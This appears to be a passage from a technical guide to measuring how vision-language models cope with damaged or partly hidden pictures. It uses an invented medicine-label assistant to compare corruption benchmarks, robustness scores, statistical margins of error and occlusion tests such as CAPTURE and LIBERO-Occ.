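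In an invented example, the label assistant reads 85% of clear labels correctly, and a certain level of motion blur or of darkness lowers this to 70%. At those levels, it confidently states a wrong strength for 24 of 100 blurred labels but only 6 of 100 dark ones. When it fails to read a dark label, it usually asks for another photograph. Blur is therefore more dangerous than darkness at equal accuracy. Comparing "high blur" with "high darkness" could not have shown this, because those settings might not lower accuracy equally.

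This method has limits:

- It can't rank models by accuracy, because every model loses about the same amount. The tester can instead compare the strength needed to cause the loss.
- The target must be well below the visual gain. A drop of 15 points makes little sense on MMMU-Pro, where removing the pictures altogether costs 11.9.
- A drop measured on 200 questions has a margin of error of around 6 points either way. The tester should choose the strength with one set of questions and measure the results with another, because the chosen setting may have reached the target by luck.
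- It doesn't show how often such damage occurs. A blur that costs 15 points may be common in real photographs or almost unknown.

### How OCR-Robust chose its corruptions

Appearance can also be measured instead of judged by eye, as Cheng, Wu and Chang (2026) did when building OCR-Robust in *How Robust is OCR-Reasoning?* The test's questions require both reading text in a picture and reasoning about it. Optical character recognition (OCR) means turning pictures of text into text.

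They began with 18 types of corruption, six models and 100 questions. For each type, they searched for settings that put the damaged picture at four fixed LPIPS distances from the original. LPIPS uses a neural network's internal features to estimate how different two pictures look to people. They then scored each type on three criteria. Impact is the average share of a model's clean accuracy that the corruption removes. Separation is the average difference between two models in the share of clean accuracy they keep. Consistency is the share of increases in severity that didn't raise accuracy. The table gives these scores as percentages for the five types they chose and three they didn't.

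| Corruption | Impact | Separation | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glass blur (chosen) | 44.5 | 25.8 | 66.7 |
| Elastic distortion (chosen) | 31.0 | 21.1 | 88.9 |
| Motion blur (chosen) | 29.2 | 31.3 | 61.1 |
| Colour shift (chosen) | 23.0 | 11.2 | 83.3 |
| Snow (chosen) | 21.7 | 21.1 | 77.8 |
| Pixelation | 46.1 | 29.5 | 72.2 |
| Gaussian noise | 11.9 | 20.5 | 61.1 |
| Frost | 2.0 | 17.4 | 72.2 |

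Glass blur removed over 20 times as much accuracy as frost at the same measured distances. This suggests that a corruption's appearance is a poor guide to how much harm it does, at least for reading text, and the evidence is stronger than in *VLM-RobustBench*. Frost probably did less harm because it changes large areas of a picture without breaking up the letters.

Cheng and colleagues left out pixelation because it made letters unrecognisable even at moderate settings, so no model could have answered. From the rest, they picked types that scored reasonably well on all three criteria and differed from one another. When they repeated the selection on 1,000 random resamples of the 100 questions, elastic distortion was chosen 98% of the time but colour shift only 44%. Because the selection favours types of damage that harm performance and distinguish between models, average scores on OCR-Robust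 don't estimate how well a model would do on ordinary photographs. The researchers say they didn't aim to simulate real-world damage.

### Why charts and tables are more fragile

The full test has 812 questions, each with a clean picture and 15 damaged copies. Of these, 482 are about documents, receipts, signs, handwriting and other text, and 330 are about charts, tables and geometry diagrams. Cheng and colleagues tested 18 systems, two of which used a separate program to extract the text and pass it to a language model. The "kept" columns show accuracy under the most harmful of the 15 conditions as a percentage of accuracy on the clean pictures.

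| Model | Text: clean accuracy | Text: kept | Charts and tables: clean accuracy | Charts and tables: kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.7 | 92.0 | 71.5 | 86.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 74.7 | 79.9 | 71.8 | 71.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 79.7 | 87.5 | 78.2 | 62.4 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 62.9 | 79.4 | 61.5 | 65.0 |
| Average of all 18 systems | | 82.6 | | 67.6 |

Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking was the most accurate model on clean charts and tables, but in its worst condition it answered only 49% correctly, compared with 62% for Gemini 3 Flash. A tester who chose between the two by their accuracy on clean images would pick the one that does worse on damaged ones.

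Colour shift was one of the main causes of the gap between the two kinds of picture. It moves the red, green and blue layers apart by 3 to 5 pixels, which leaves coloured fringes like those of a badly aligned print. At the highest severity, several models lost more than 40% of their clean accuracy on charts, tables and diagrams. Cheng and colleagues suggest that such pictures depend on fine visual cues. The fringes can split a thin line in a graph into three or make it hard to match to its colour in the legend. The language prior may also play a part, because a model can use the surrounding words to fill in a damaged word in a letter but can rarely work out a blurred number from the other numbers in a table.

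The experiment didn't test either explanation, and picture size could account for some of the gap. The researchers set the shift in pixels regardless of picture size, so it would harm small charts more than large scans. A tester can check this by setting the shift as a fraction of the text height.

The scores also partly reflect the language prior rather than use of the image. GPT-5.4 answered about 17% of the questions correctly with no picture. Many of these questions contained everything needed to answer them, such as the numbers in a mathematics problem.

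Real photographs often have several faults at once, and their effects don't simply add up. Cheng and colleagues tested pairs of corruptions at middle severity on GPT-5.1, which scored 61.6% on clean text pictures. Pixelation with snow lowered the score by 12.7 points, nearly twice the sum of their separate effects, while elastic distortion with pixelation lowered it by less than the two did separately. These figures come from one model and 482 questions, so the smaller differences could be chance. For the label assistant, the tester should include dim light with motion blur as a separate condition, because a phone uses a longer exposure in a dim room, which makes blur more likely.

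## Scoring the damage

A graded corruption test can produce more than a hundred accuracy figures for each model. Researchers condense them into a few scores, and which model looks more robust can depend on the score they choose. It can also depend on chance, because models often differ by only a few correct answers.

### One set of results, six scores

In this invented example, two models answer the same questions with clear pictures, with no pictures, and with pictures damaged in three ways, each at one severity. The last column shows a weak reference model. All figures are percentages of correct answers.

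| | Model A | Model B | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear pictures | 90 | 70 | 60 |
| No pictures | 40 | 50 | |
| Blur | 70 | 58 | 40 |
| Darkness | 84 | 62 | 50 |
| Compression | 86 | 63 | 50 |

Six common scores answer different questions about these results:

- Average accuracy drop: how many points does damage cost? Model A loses 20, 6 and 4 points, an average of 10.
- Worst-case drop: how much does the most harmful condition cost? For Model A, this is blur, at 20 points.
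- Mean corruption error (mCE): how many errors does the model make on damaged pictures, compared with the reference? For each type of damage, divide the model's error rate by the reference's, adding up the severities first if there are several. Then average the ratios. For Model A, they are 30/60, 16/50 and 14/50, an average of 37%.
- Average retention: what share of its clean accuracy does the model keep? Model A keeps 70/90, 84/90 and 86/90, an average of 89%.
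- Worst-case retention: what share does it keep in the most harmful condition? Model A keeps 70/90, or 78%.
- Relative corruption error (RCE): what share of the picture's value does damage destroy? Divide the drop by the visual gain. For Model A, this is 10/50, or 20%.

| Score | Model A | Model B | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average drop | 10 points | 9 points | B |
| Worst-case drop | 20 points | 12 points | B |
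| mCE | 37% | 73% | A |
| Average retention | 89% | 87% | A |
| Worst-case retention | 78% | 83% | B |
| RCE | 20% | 45% | A |

Model A is more accurate in every condition with a picture, but Model B has the better result on half of the scores, partly because its accuracy was lower to begin with and had less room to fall. Someone choosing a model for the label assistant should start with accuracy on damaged photographs, weighted by how often each kind of damage occurs. The drop in accuracy is more useful for deciding whether to invest in better photographs.

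Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced mCE with AlexNet, an early image classifier, as the reference. Saxena and colleagues instead used the model with the lowest clean accuracy on each test, which on MMBench was Gemma 3. The score mixes the effect of damage with ordinary errors. Qwen3-VL-30B had the best mCE on MMBench, at 62.9%, but its error rate on clean pictures was already 63.3% of Gemma's (9.3% against 14.7%), so its mCE would have been about the same on undamaged pictures.

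Cheng and colleagues use the two retention scores in OCR-Robust. When averaging, they count any ratio above 1 as 1. This removes chance gains but not chance losses, so a model unaffected by damage would still tend to score slightly below 100%. A weak system can also have high retention. On charts, tables and geometry diagrams, a text-extraction program paired with GPT-5.1 had the highest average retention of the 18 systems, at 98.2%, but answered only 26.4% of questions about the clean images correctly.

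Cheng and colleagues penalise such imbalance by multiplying clean accuracy, average retention and worst-case retention, all as fractions, and taking the cube root. The text-extraction system had the lowest score, 0.593. But models with similar scores can differ in worst-case retention. The 38-billion and 14-billion-parameter versions of InternVL3.5 scored 0.722 and 0.720, although the larger one kept only 65% of its accuracy in its worst condition and the smaller one kept 74%.

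### When the drop exceeds the visual gain

Dividing the drop by the visual gain makes tests comparable even when they depend on their pictures to different degrees. In *VLM-RobustBench*, strong upsampling lowered the nine models' scores by over three times as many points on MMBench as on MMMU-Pro. As a share of the visual gain, the two drops are similar, at 65.6% and 72.9%.

An RCE above 100% means that the model does worse with the damaged picture than with none. Qwen3-VL-4B crossed this line on MMMU-Pro. It scored 31.5% with clean pictures and had a visual gain of 7.1 points, so it scored 24.4% without pictures. The worst corruption lowered its score by 7.4 points, to 24.1%, which gives an RCE of 7.4/7.1, or 104%. Saxena and colleagues call such corruptions "truly adversarial", but the gap of 0.3 points is only one or two questions, so a safer reading is that the damaged pictures did not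 help the model.

### Flipped answers

As with changes in picture size, accuracy can barely change even when many answers flip, because flips in opposite directions cancel out. In *Benchmarking Corruption Robustness of LVLMs*, Sui, Li and colleagues (2025) gave the model Falcon2-VLM 849 questions with slightly warped pictures. Its accuracy rose by only 0.4 points, but 66 answers went from right to wrong and 69 from wrong to right, so 16% of its answers flipped.

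With the label assistant, a lucky correction for one user doesn't help another who receives a wrong dose, so testers should report the number of corrections and the number of new errors separately.

Saxena and colleagues found that on MMBench, 1.79% of answers went from right to wrong at low severity and 1.05% went from wrong to right. At high severity, the figures were 6.33% and 1.78%. Chance alone would not make the harmful changes grow so much faster than the helpful ones.

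### How large a difference chance can produce

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random sample of all the questions that it could have contained. A different sample would give a slightly different score, and the standard error (SE) estimates the typical size of that variation. When two sets of results come from the same questions, Miller recommends working with the difference on each question:

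SE = √(Σ(dᵢ − d̄)² / (n(n − 1))).

Here n is the number of questions, dᵢ is the difference on question i, and d̄ is the average difference. To compare clean with damaged pictures, let dᵢ be 1 if the answer goes from right to wrong, −1 if it goes from wrong to right, and 0 otherwise. If h is the share of harmful changes and g the share of helpful ones, the formula becomes, almost exactly,

SE = √((h + g − (h − g)²) / n).

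The low-severity figures for MMBench describe a typical mild corruption. With h = 0.0179, g = 0.0105 and 869 questions,

SE = √((0.0284 − 0.0074²) / 869) = 0.0057,

or 0.57 percentage points. The 95% margin is 1.96 times this, or 1.1 points either way. The measured drop of 0.74 points therefore fits anything from a gain of 0.4 to a loss of 1.9. A tester who ignored the pairing and treated the two runs as separate samples would get a standard error of about 1.6 points, nearly three times as large.

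Saxena and colleagues call a drop of one point or less "benign" and report the share of the 42 mild corruptions that are benign for each model. With a margin of error of 1.1 points, a measured drop of exactly one point could reflect a true drop of zero or two. On MMBench, Molmo2-8B's share was 90.5% and Qwen3-VL-4B's was 88.1%. They differ by one corruption, and one or two questions could have moved it across the one-point threshold. Detecting a true one-point drop four times out of five would take about 2,200 questions. The full MMBench set they sampled from has 4,329.

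Chance affects worst-case scores more because each is the largest of many measured drops. If damage had no effect and each measured drop varied independently with a standard error of 0.57 points, the largest of 15 drops would typically be about 1.0 point, and the largest of 133 about 1.5. Worst-case drops from tests with different numbers of conditions are therefore not directly comparable.

RCE becomes unstable when the visual gain is small. Suppose that removing the pictures from the 532 MMMU-Pro questions changed a fifth of Qwen3-VL-4B's answers from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The 95% range for its visual gain would then run from about 3 to 11 points, so the same 7.4-point drop could give an RCE between about 70% and 220%.

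Making a model's answers repeatable doesn't remove this uncertainty. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates the randomness in a model's answers to a given question from the randomness in which questions the test contains. In Wang's example, two models always give the same answers to 100 true-or-false questions, and one gets 50 right and the other 52. Such a score typically varies by five questions from one sample of questions to another, so a two-question lead doesn't reliably show that the second model is better. Asking each question several times and averaging the results reduces only the randomness in the answers.

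Comparing two models usually needs a larger margin than comparing clean and damaged pictures on one model, because two models' answers differ on more questions. Wang found that, as a rule of thumb, the standard error of the difference between two models is about the same as that of one model's score. For 869 questions and 88% accuracy, this is 1.1 points, so the models would have to differ by about 2 points for the gap to be unlikely to be chance.

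Several damaged copies of one photograph don't count as independent questions either. A tester with 200 photographs and 15 copies of each has 3,000 answers, but should average the changes for each photograph and then use n = 200. Miller found that ignoring such groups made the standard error on one reading test three times too small. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses a check that can catch this kind of mistake by comparing two sets of answers from the same model under the same conditions, where any difference must be due to chance.

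### Choosing questions that separate models

Many questions in a standard test do little to compare models' robustness, because models give the same answer however damaged the picture is. Sui and colleagues built Bench-C, published in November 2025, to exclude such questions. They took about 4,000 multiple-choice questions from six existing tests and damaged the pictures with 19 types of corruption at five severities. Three small models, MoonDream2, InternVL3-1B and Ovis2-1B, answered the questions.

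For each model and type of corruption, the researchers measured how much the answer to a question varied across the five severities:

inconsistency = (1 − Σπₖ²) / (1 − 1/K).

K is the number of options, and πₖ is the share of the five answers that chose option k. Five identical answers score 0. On a question with four options, three answers of A and two of B score (1 − 0.36 − 0.16) / 0.75 = 0.64. The researchers averaged this score over all corruptions and the three models, and removed questions with an average of 0. They scored the rest on inconsistency and on how much each differed from the questions already chosen. The 849 questions with above-average scores became Bench-C.

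The table shows the results for 13 other models. The "share lost" column divides the drop by the accuracy above 25%, the expected accuracy from guessing if every question had four options. The last column is a score that also accounts for confidence.

| Model | Clean accuracy (%) | Drop (points) | Share lost (%) | Robustness Alignment Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emu3-Chat | 35.2 | 4.1 | 40 | −0.059 |
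| Monkey-Chat | 41.7 | 5.2 | 31 | −0.076 |
| Gemma 3 | 42.8 | 6.1 | 34 | −0.077 |
| Falcon2-VLM | 44.1 | 4.0 | 21 | −0.067 |
| Eagle-X5 | 45.1 | 6.9 | 34 | −0.085 |
| mPLUG-Owl3 | 46.5 | 4.9 | 23 | −0.059 |
| Idefics3 | 56.1 | 9.4 | 30 | −0.110 |
| Molmo | 56.5 | 7.2 | 23 | −0.088 |
| SAIL-VL-1.6 | 58.0 | 6.3 | 19 | −0.082 |
| DeepSeek-VL2-Small | 59.4 | 8.9 | 26 | −0.093 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 60.4 | 9.8 | 28 | −0.109 |
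| Kimi-VL | 63.0 | 9.6 | 25 | −0.105 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 66.7 | 11.5 | 28 | −0.129 |

Sui and colleagues observe that more accurate models tend to be more fragile, and suggest that these models depend on fine details that damage destroys. But more accurate models also start further above chance, so their scores can fall further. Emu3-Chat had one of the smallest drops, yet it lost about 40% of its margin over guessing, the largest share in the table. Qwen2.5-VL had the largest drop but lost 28% of its margin, and it still answered about 55% of the questions correctly with damaged pictures, compared with 31% for Emu3-Chat.

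The selection may also favour some systems. The inconsistency formula doesn't use the correct answer, so it can't distinguish questions that damage makes hard from those that were always too hard for the small models and led them to guess differently each time. A larger model might answer the second kind correctly at every severity. None of the 13 models belongs to the same family as a selector, but those with training data or components similar to a selector's may answer the same questions inconsistently and so look more fragile. Sui and colleagues also give the most inconsistent questions extra weight in the results, which would strengthen such a bias. Repeating the selection with three different models would show whether the ranking depends on which selectors are used.

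### Adding confidence to the score

The Robustness Alignment Score (RAS) compares the probabilities that a model gives to the answer options before and after damage. It combines two quantities:

- Uncertainty, S = −Σ pₖ log pₖ / log K, where pₖ is the probability of option k. It is 0 if one option has all the probability and 1 if all options are equally likely.
- Calibration error, C, which is the gap between the highest probability and 1 if the answer is right, or between the highest probability and 0 if it is wrong.

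If ΔS and ΔC are the changes from the clean to the damaged picture,

RAS = −ΔC − [ΔC]₊ × [−ΔS]₊ − [ΔS]₊ × [−ΔC]₊,

where [x]₊ means x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. Higher values are better. The second term penalises growing overconfidence, when the model becomes more certain while its calibration error rises. The third penalises what Sui and colleagues call hesitation, when the model becomes less certain although its calibration error falls.

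Take a question about the metformin box with four strengths as options, of which 850 mg is correct. With a clear picture, the model gives 850 mg a probability of 0.70 and the others 0.10 each, so S is 0.678 and C is 0.30. With a blurred picture, it gives 500 mg a probability of 0.85 and the others 0.05 each, so S is 0.424 and C is 0.85. Then ΔS is −0.25, ΔC is 0.55, and

RAS = −0.55 − 0.55 × 0.25 = −0.69.

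The table compares this with two other invented cases, in which the probability of the model's top answer falls from 0.70 to 0.40 and the other options share the rest equally.

| Clear picture | Blurred picture | ΔS | ΔC | RAS | Sui and colleagues' label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, 0.70 | Wrong, 0.85 | −0.25 | +0.55 | −0.69 | Overconfident |
| Wrong, 0.70 | Wrong, 0.40 | +0.28 | −0.30 | +0.22 | Hesitant |
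| Right, 0.70 | Right, 0.40 | +0.28 | +0.30 | −0.30 | Degraded |

Overconfidence is the most dangerous of these for the label assistant, because nothing in the reply would prompt the user to check the box. Hesitation can be useful because it could lead the app to ask for another photograph, but in the second case the penalty still reduces the score from 0.30 to 0.22. The third model gets a negative score even though it reads the blurred label correctly and its lower confidence is reasonable.

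The calibration term has a more basic problem, which is that it can give an overconfident model a lower "calibration error" than a well-calibrated one. Calibration describes many answers together. For example, a well-calibrated model is right about 60% of the answers it gives with 60% confidence. For those answers, C averages 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48. If the model claimed complete certainty about the same answers, C would average 0.40.

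RAS ranks the 13 models in almost the same order as the accuracy drop does. No model moves by more than two places, and the correlation between the two rankings is 0.96. Sui and colleagues emphasise the disagreements, such as Falcon2-VLM having a smaller accuracy drop than mPLUG-Owl3 but a worse RAS. The score is more informative for individual questions, where it can show a loss of confidence before the answer changes. Calculating it requires the probability of each option, which many closed models don't provide.

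### When mild damage raises accuracy

*Demystifying the Visual Quality Paradox in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Xing, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports that some models do better on damaged pictures. The table shows its results on MathVista, a test of mathematical reasoning about pictures, as percentages of correct answers.

| Model | Clean | Noise | Motion blur | Defocus blur | Snow | Fog |
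|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 23.3 | 24.2 | 24.4 | 24.4 | 24.1 | 24.8 |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 26.5 | 29.8 | 25.2 | 25.7 | 28.7 | 30.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 61.6 | 57.5 | 56.6 | 56.5 | 52.9 | 61.6 |
| VLM-R1 | 63.1 | 60.7 | 57.5 | 59.0 | 53.3 | 63.2 |

Nearly all the gains were in the two weaker models. On TextVQA, which asks questions about text in images, every type of damage lowered all four models' scores.

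Chance could explain many of the gains. The five damaged scores in each row are compared with the same clean score, so if that score was low by chance, all five could look like improvements. On MathVista's standard 1,000-question test, if damage switched 10% of LLaVA-1.5's answers between right and wrong, the standard error of the change in score would be 1 point, about the same as the model's average gain of 1.1.

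LLaVA-1.6's gain of 4.2 points in fog is harder to attribute to the choice of questions, but the fog results look unreliable. Phi-3-Vision and Phi-3.5-Vision have identical fog and clean scores in every category of two tests, so a processing error may have left those pictures without fog. If LLaVA-1.6 was also tested on pictures without fog, the 4.2 points would only reflect how much its score varies between runs on clean pictures.

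Sui and colleagues tested 13 models on 19 corruptions, and at the lowest severity accuracy rose in 28 of the 247 combinations. The largest gain was 1.3 points, for Falcon2-VLM with slightly brightened pictures, where 40 answers went from wrong to right and 29 from right to wrong. That gain has a standard error of 1.0 point, and none of the 28 gains exceeds its 95% margin. Chance is a simpler explanation than the one given by Sui and colleagues, who call the gains illusory because the average RAS was negative in every case. If mild damage had no effect, close to half of the combinations would have shown a gain, so the small number suggests that even mild damage usually does some harm.

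The language prior is another possible explanation. A model that makes little use of the pictures loses little when they are damaged, so small random changes can easily raise its score. Qwen3-VL-4B, which had the smallest visual gain on MMMU-Pro in Saxena and colleagues' study, improved in about three-quarters of the damaged settings. Molmo2-8B, with the second smallest, improved in 51%. But Gemma 3 also had a fairly small visual gain and improved in only 3%. A run without pictures would show whether the LLaVA models' low scores on MathVista depend on the pictures at all.

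Xing and colleagues suggest that damage may also bring a real benefit by making models concentrate on the parts of the picture that matter for the question. They found that LLaVA-1.5's attention on ScienceQA, a test of school science, generally became more concentrated as damage increased. But its accuracy on the test's picture questions rose with noise and both kinds of blur and fell with snow and fog, so more concentrated attention didn't reliably lead to better answers.

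A tester who sees scores rise on damaged pictures should repeat the clean run, add a run without pictures, and then try the same damage on new questions. If scores rise again on the new questions and the model scores much higher with pictures than without them, a real benefit is the most likely explanation, and it may be worth adding the change to the app's preprocessing.

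## Testing hidden and partly hidden objects

Occlusion is when one object hides all or part of another, as when a thumb covers a label. It removes visual information in one place and leaves the rest of the picture sharp, whereas blur and noise degrade the whole picture.

Suppose a user photographs a foil strip of tablets with a thumb over part of it. Questions about the photograph can call for three different abilities:

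- What strength does the foil state, if the thumb covers the lower half of the digits? The model has to recognise something from its visible part.
- How many pockets does the strip have, if the thumb covers three of them? The model has to infer the hidden pockets from the regular rows.
- How many tablets are left? A covered pocket may be full or empty, so the model has to notice that the thumb hides something relevant and say that the photograph doesn't settle the question.

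### What a random patch covers

General corruption tests, including *VLM-RobustBench*, treat occlusion as one more change to the pixels. The simplest version puts a black patch in a random place, which usually misses the object being tested. For example, a square picture might have a patch one fifth as wide as the picture and an object one twentieth as wide, well away from the edges. Along each side, the patch's possible starting positions span 0.8 of the picture's width. The patch overlaps the object in a 0.25-wide range of those positions and covers it completely in a 0.15-wide range. The chance of touching the object is therefore (0.25 / 0.8)², or 10%, and the chance of hiding it is (0.15 / 0.8)², or 3.5%. A model could fail whenever the patch touched the object and still lose only about 10% of its correct answers.

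A patch that covers part of an object tests whether a model can recognize the object from the part still visible. If the patch covers the whole object, the picture may no longer contain any evidence for the recorded answer, and the test then marks a model wrong for saying that the object can't be identified. A randomly placed patch also can't test whether a model infers a hidden object from its surroundings, because the surroundings may not reveal what the object is.

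### Counting behind a box

*CAPTURE* (Pothiraj, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2025) uses objects arranged in regular patterns, so that a model can infer the hidden ones. A black box covers some of the objects, and the prompt tells the model to assume that the pattern continues behind it and to count all the objects, including the hidden ones.

The real set has 924 photographs of 92 kinds of object, such as bottle caps and bread rolls. On average, a photograph shows 61 objects and the box hides 14. The researchers placed each box by hand so that enough of the pattern stayed visible. The synthetic set has 1,250 pictures of 5 to 15 dots or squares arranged in rectangles, circles or triangles, and the box hides an average of 2.7. Both sets include a version of each picture without the box.

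The error measure is the symmetric mean absolute percentage error (sMAPE):

sMAPE = 100 × average of |y − ŷ| / (y + ŷ),

where y is the true count and ŷ is the model's. GPT-4o counted 16 bread rolls where there were 20, which gives 4/36, or 11%. A reply without a usable number scores 100%.

| Model | Real, no box | Real, with box | Synthetic, no box | Synthetic, with box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13.3 | 14.8 | 5.9 | 9.7 |
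| InternVL2 | 26.2 | 32.9 | 16.4 | 17.6 |
| Molmo | 25.9 | 32.5 | 8.4 | 17.7 |
| Qwen2-VL | 19.0 | 29.3 | 6.6 | 11.7 |

Three students who each did 100 boxed pictures from each set had errors of 3.8% on the real pictures and 0.9% on the synthetic ones. The models did worse with the box in every case, but most of their error on the real photographs was present without it. A high error on the boxed pictures alone would therefore be weak evidence that a model struggles with occlusion.

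To distinguish failures to see the visible objects from failures to infer the hidden ones, Pothiraj and colleagues gave three of the models extra information about the boxed photographs. One version of the prompt listed the coordinates of the visible objects, and another listed the coordinates of all the objects. In a third trial, an image generator filled in the area behind the box.

| Model | Box only | Visible coordinates | All coordinates | Filled-in picture |
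|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.8 | 9.2 | 2.9 | 15.9 |
| InternVL2 | 32.9 | 25.1 | 17.5 | 31.1 |
| Qwen2-VL | 29.3 | 17.7 | 9.6 | 22.6 |

Giving GPT-4o the coordinates of the visible objects reduced its error by 5.6 points, which is roughly the error caused by failing to see those objects. Adding the hidden objects' coordinates reduced it by another 6.3 points, roughly the error caused by failing to infer them. The last 2.9 points came from miscounting the list of coordinates. This split is approximate because coordinates also turn the pattern into arithmetic, which makes inference easier. The filled-in pictures helped less, partly because the generator sometimes continued the pattern incorrectly.

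GPT-4o named the right shape in 79% of the boxed synthetic pictures and Qwen2-VL in 86%, so recognising the pattern was not the main obstacle. But when asked only for the number of hidden objects in the real photographs, GPT-4o had an error of 26%, Qwen2-VL 33% and Molmo 97%. GPT-4o also tended to give totals that fit neatly into a grid, such as 8, 9, 10 and 12.

CountGD, a specialised program that counts only visible objects, had an error of 10.3% on the 149 boxed photographs from outside its training data. Giving its count to the VLMs reduced their errors, but the combination still did worse overall than CountGD alone, so ignoring the hidden objects was more accurate than having these models estimate them.

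### What has changed since

Those four models date from 2024, and ordinary counting has improved greatly since. *Give the Model a Finger* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.7 Flash can count up to about 150 dots exactly, ten times the largest number in the synthetic CAPTURE pictures. On Roboflow's *Object Counting Benchmark*, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Neon scored 92 to 93% in November 2026. According to the survey *Object Counting Across Modalities* (2026), VLMs now often match or beat specialised counters if the prompt tells them to locate each object first. Failing to see objects therefore probably causes much less error on CAPTURE in current models, but these results don't show whether inference has improved as much.

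Partly hidden objects remain harder. *HoloCount* (Deng, Qiao and Wan, 2026) includes 103 questions about heavily overlapping objects and 182 plain counting questions. The table gives the percentage of exact answers.

| Model | Plain counting | Heavy overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 76.4 | 36.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 78.0 | 43.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 86.8 | 64.1 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 89.0 | 61.2 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 90.7 | 65.0 |

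Across three generations of small Qwen models, the gap fell from 40 points to 23. The two sets of questions use different photographs, so object size or crowding may explain some of the gap. Each score in the last column is based on only 103 questions, so its margin of error is about 9 points either way.

### When there is no pattern to continue

Arib, Akter and colleagues (2025) argue in *Counting Through Occlusion* that continuing a pattern works only where objects are regularly arranged, and that in most natural scenes they aren't. The CAPTURE researchers accept the same limit. If a box covers part of a random pile of coins, nobody can say how many coins are behind it.

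To test counting in irregular scenes, Arib and colleagues put black rectangles on images from two existing counting datasets, one of varied objects and one of car parks seen from above. They centred each rectangle on a marked object and aimed to hide 25 to 35% of the objects in every image. They also extended the counting model CountGD into CountOCC, which reconstructs the encoder's output for the area behind each rectangle from the visible surroundings, the object's name and a few examples.

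CountOCC's average error on the varied objects was 11.4 per picture, compared with 14.4 for CountGD. Within the covered areas, its error was 5.8, compared with 18.2 for CountGD. CountOCC also reduced the error by 50% on the car parks, 29% on the real CAPTURE photographs, and 17% on photographs of crowds, where people naturally hide one another. It did slightly worse than CountGD on pictures with nothing covered.

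This is good evidence that a counter can learn to allow for hidden objects, but it doesn't directly test the argument about patterns. The researchers didn't score regular and irregular scenes separately or test any general VLM. CountOCC also receives the rectangle's location, and it counts only visible objects without that information.

If every picture hides about 30% of its objects, a program can multiply the visible count by 1.43 and get within about 7% of the true total without examining the scene any further. A tester can prevent this by varying the share widely and including masks that hide none of the objects being counted.

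### Noticing that something is hidden

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Isn't Knowing*, tested whether models recognise that a view doesn't allow an answer. In computer-generated rooms, they placed one piece of furniture on the line between the camera and a target object. They measured the visible fraction as

r = target pixels visible with the obstacle / target pixels visible without it.

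They counted the target as fully hidden if r was below 0.05, and made "cannot determine" the right answer to questions about its position, distance or size. For partly hidden targets, they kept only questions that human reviewers could still answer. The table gives percentages for five of the eight models.

| Model | Answerable questions correct | Unanswerable questions recognised | "Cannot determine" replies that were right |
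|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43.7 | 63.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-5-mini | 66.2 | 8.4 | 62.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.0 | 21.1 | 52.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 63.3 | 51.4 | 61.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 52.0 | 45.5 | 50.4 |

GPT-4o recognised the most unanswerable questions, mainly because it declined to answer so often. The models did well when asked directly whether the target was visible, so they could often detect the obstruction even when their other answers didn't take it into account. Prompting GPT-5-mini to check the evidence before answering raised its recognition of unanswerable questions from 8% to 30%, but lowered its accuracy on answerable ones from 66% to 55%.

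### Real obstacles in front of a robot

*LIBERO-Occ* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models can control a robot arm from a camera picture and an instruction when objects are hidden. It uses 2,000 simulated tasks, such as putting a bowl in a drawer. The researchers placed a solid object between the camera and something the task required, rather than painting a patch on the picture. They rejected scenes where the obstacle hid too little or nearly everything, or collided with other objects. They also replayed a recorded demonstration to confirm that the arm could still complete the task.

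The table gives success rates in percent with only the main camera. The last three columns split the obstructed tasks by what the obstacle hid.

| Model | Original tasks | With obstacle | Object to pick up | Destination | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 95.8 | 48.0 | 35.2 | 77.9 | 16.6 |
| π-0.5 | 90.0 | 40.6 | 29.8 | 67.9 | 9.7 |
| UniVLA | 88.3 | 57.1 | 47.8 | 81.9 | 28.0 |

Hiding the object to be picked up did much more harm than hiding its destination, probably because grasping an object requires a more exact position than putting it down.

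An obstacle might also confuse a model simply by being an extra object in the scene. Adding a second camera on the robot's wrist helps to rule this out. It raised success by 2 to 8 points on the original tasks and by 22 to 46 points on the obstructed ones, so the missing view accounts for much of the loss. Placing the same obstacle off to the side would have been a more direct check. The replay proves that the arm can reach the object, but it doesn't depend on the camera, so it can't prove that the picture shows where the object is.

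### Placing the mask and its control

A tester can build these checks into one procedure:

1. Mark the region that decides the answer. On a medicine box, this is the printed strength and not the whole box.
2. Cover different shares of that region, from none to all, and record the visible fraction.
3. Make a control copy with a mask of the same size, shape and colour over something irrelevant in the same photograph. It should cover similar print, because a mask on blank cardboard might disturb the model less. Both copies keep the original dimensions, so the layout of tokens doesn't change.
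4. Have people who haven't seen the original answer from the masked copy. Separate the cases where they can read the answer, infer it from something else in view, or do neither. *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?* (2026) makes a similar division when it blurs parts of scientific figures, and it also allows for replies that admit a problem and then invent an answer anyway.
5. Keep the reasoning setting the same throughout. *Seeing Right, Writing Wrong* (2026) found that leading closed models produced hidden reasoning in 52 to 100% of calls that asked for a direct answer. In HoloCount, turning reasoning on raised the Qwen3.5 models' overall scores by 11 to 15 points.
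6. Repeat some cases with real thumbs, stickers and neighbouring boxes. A black rectangle makes it obvious that something is missing, while a box standing in front of another may look like an ordinary scene.

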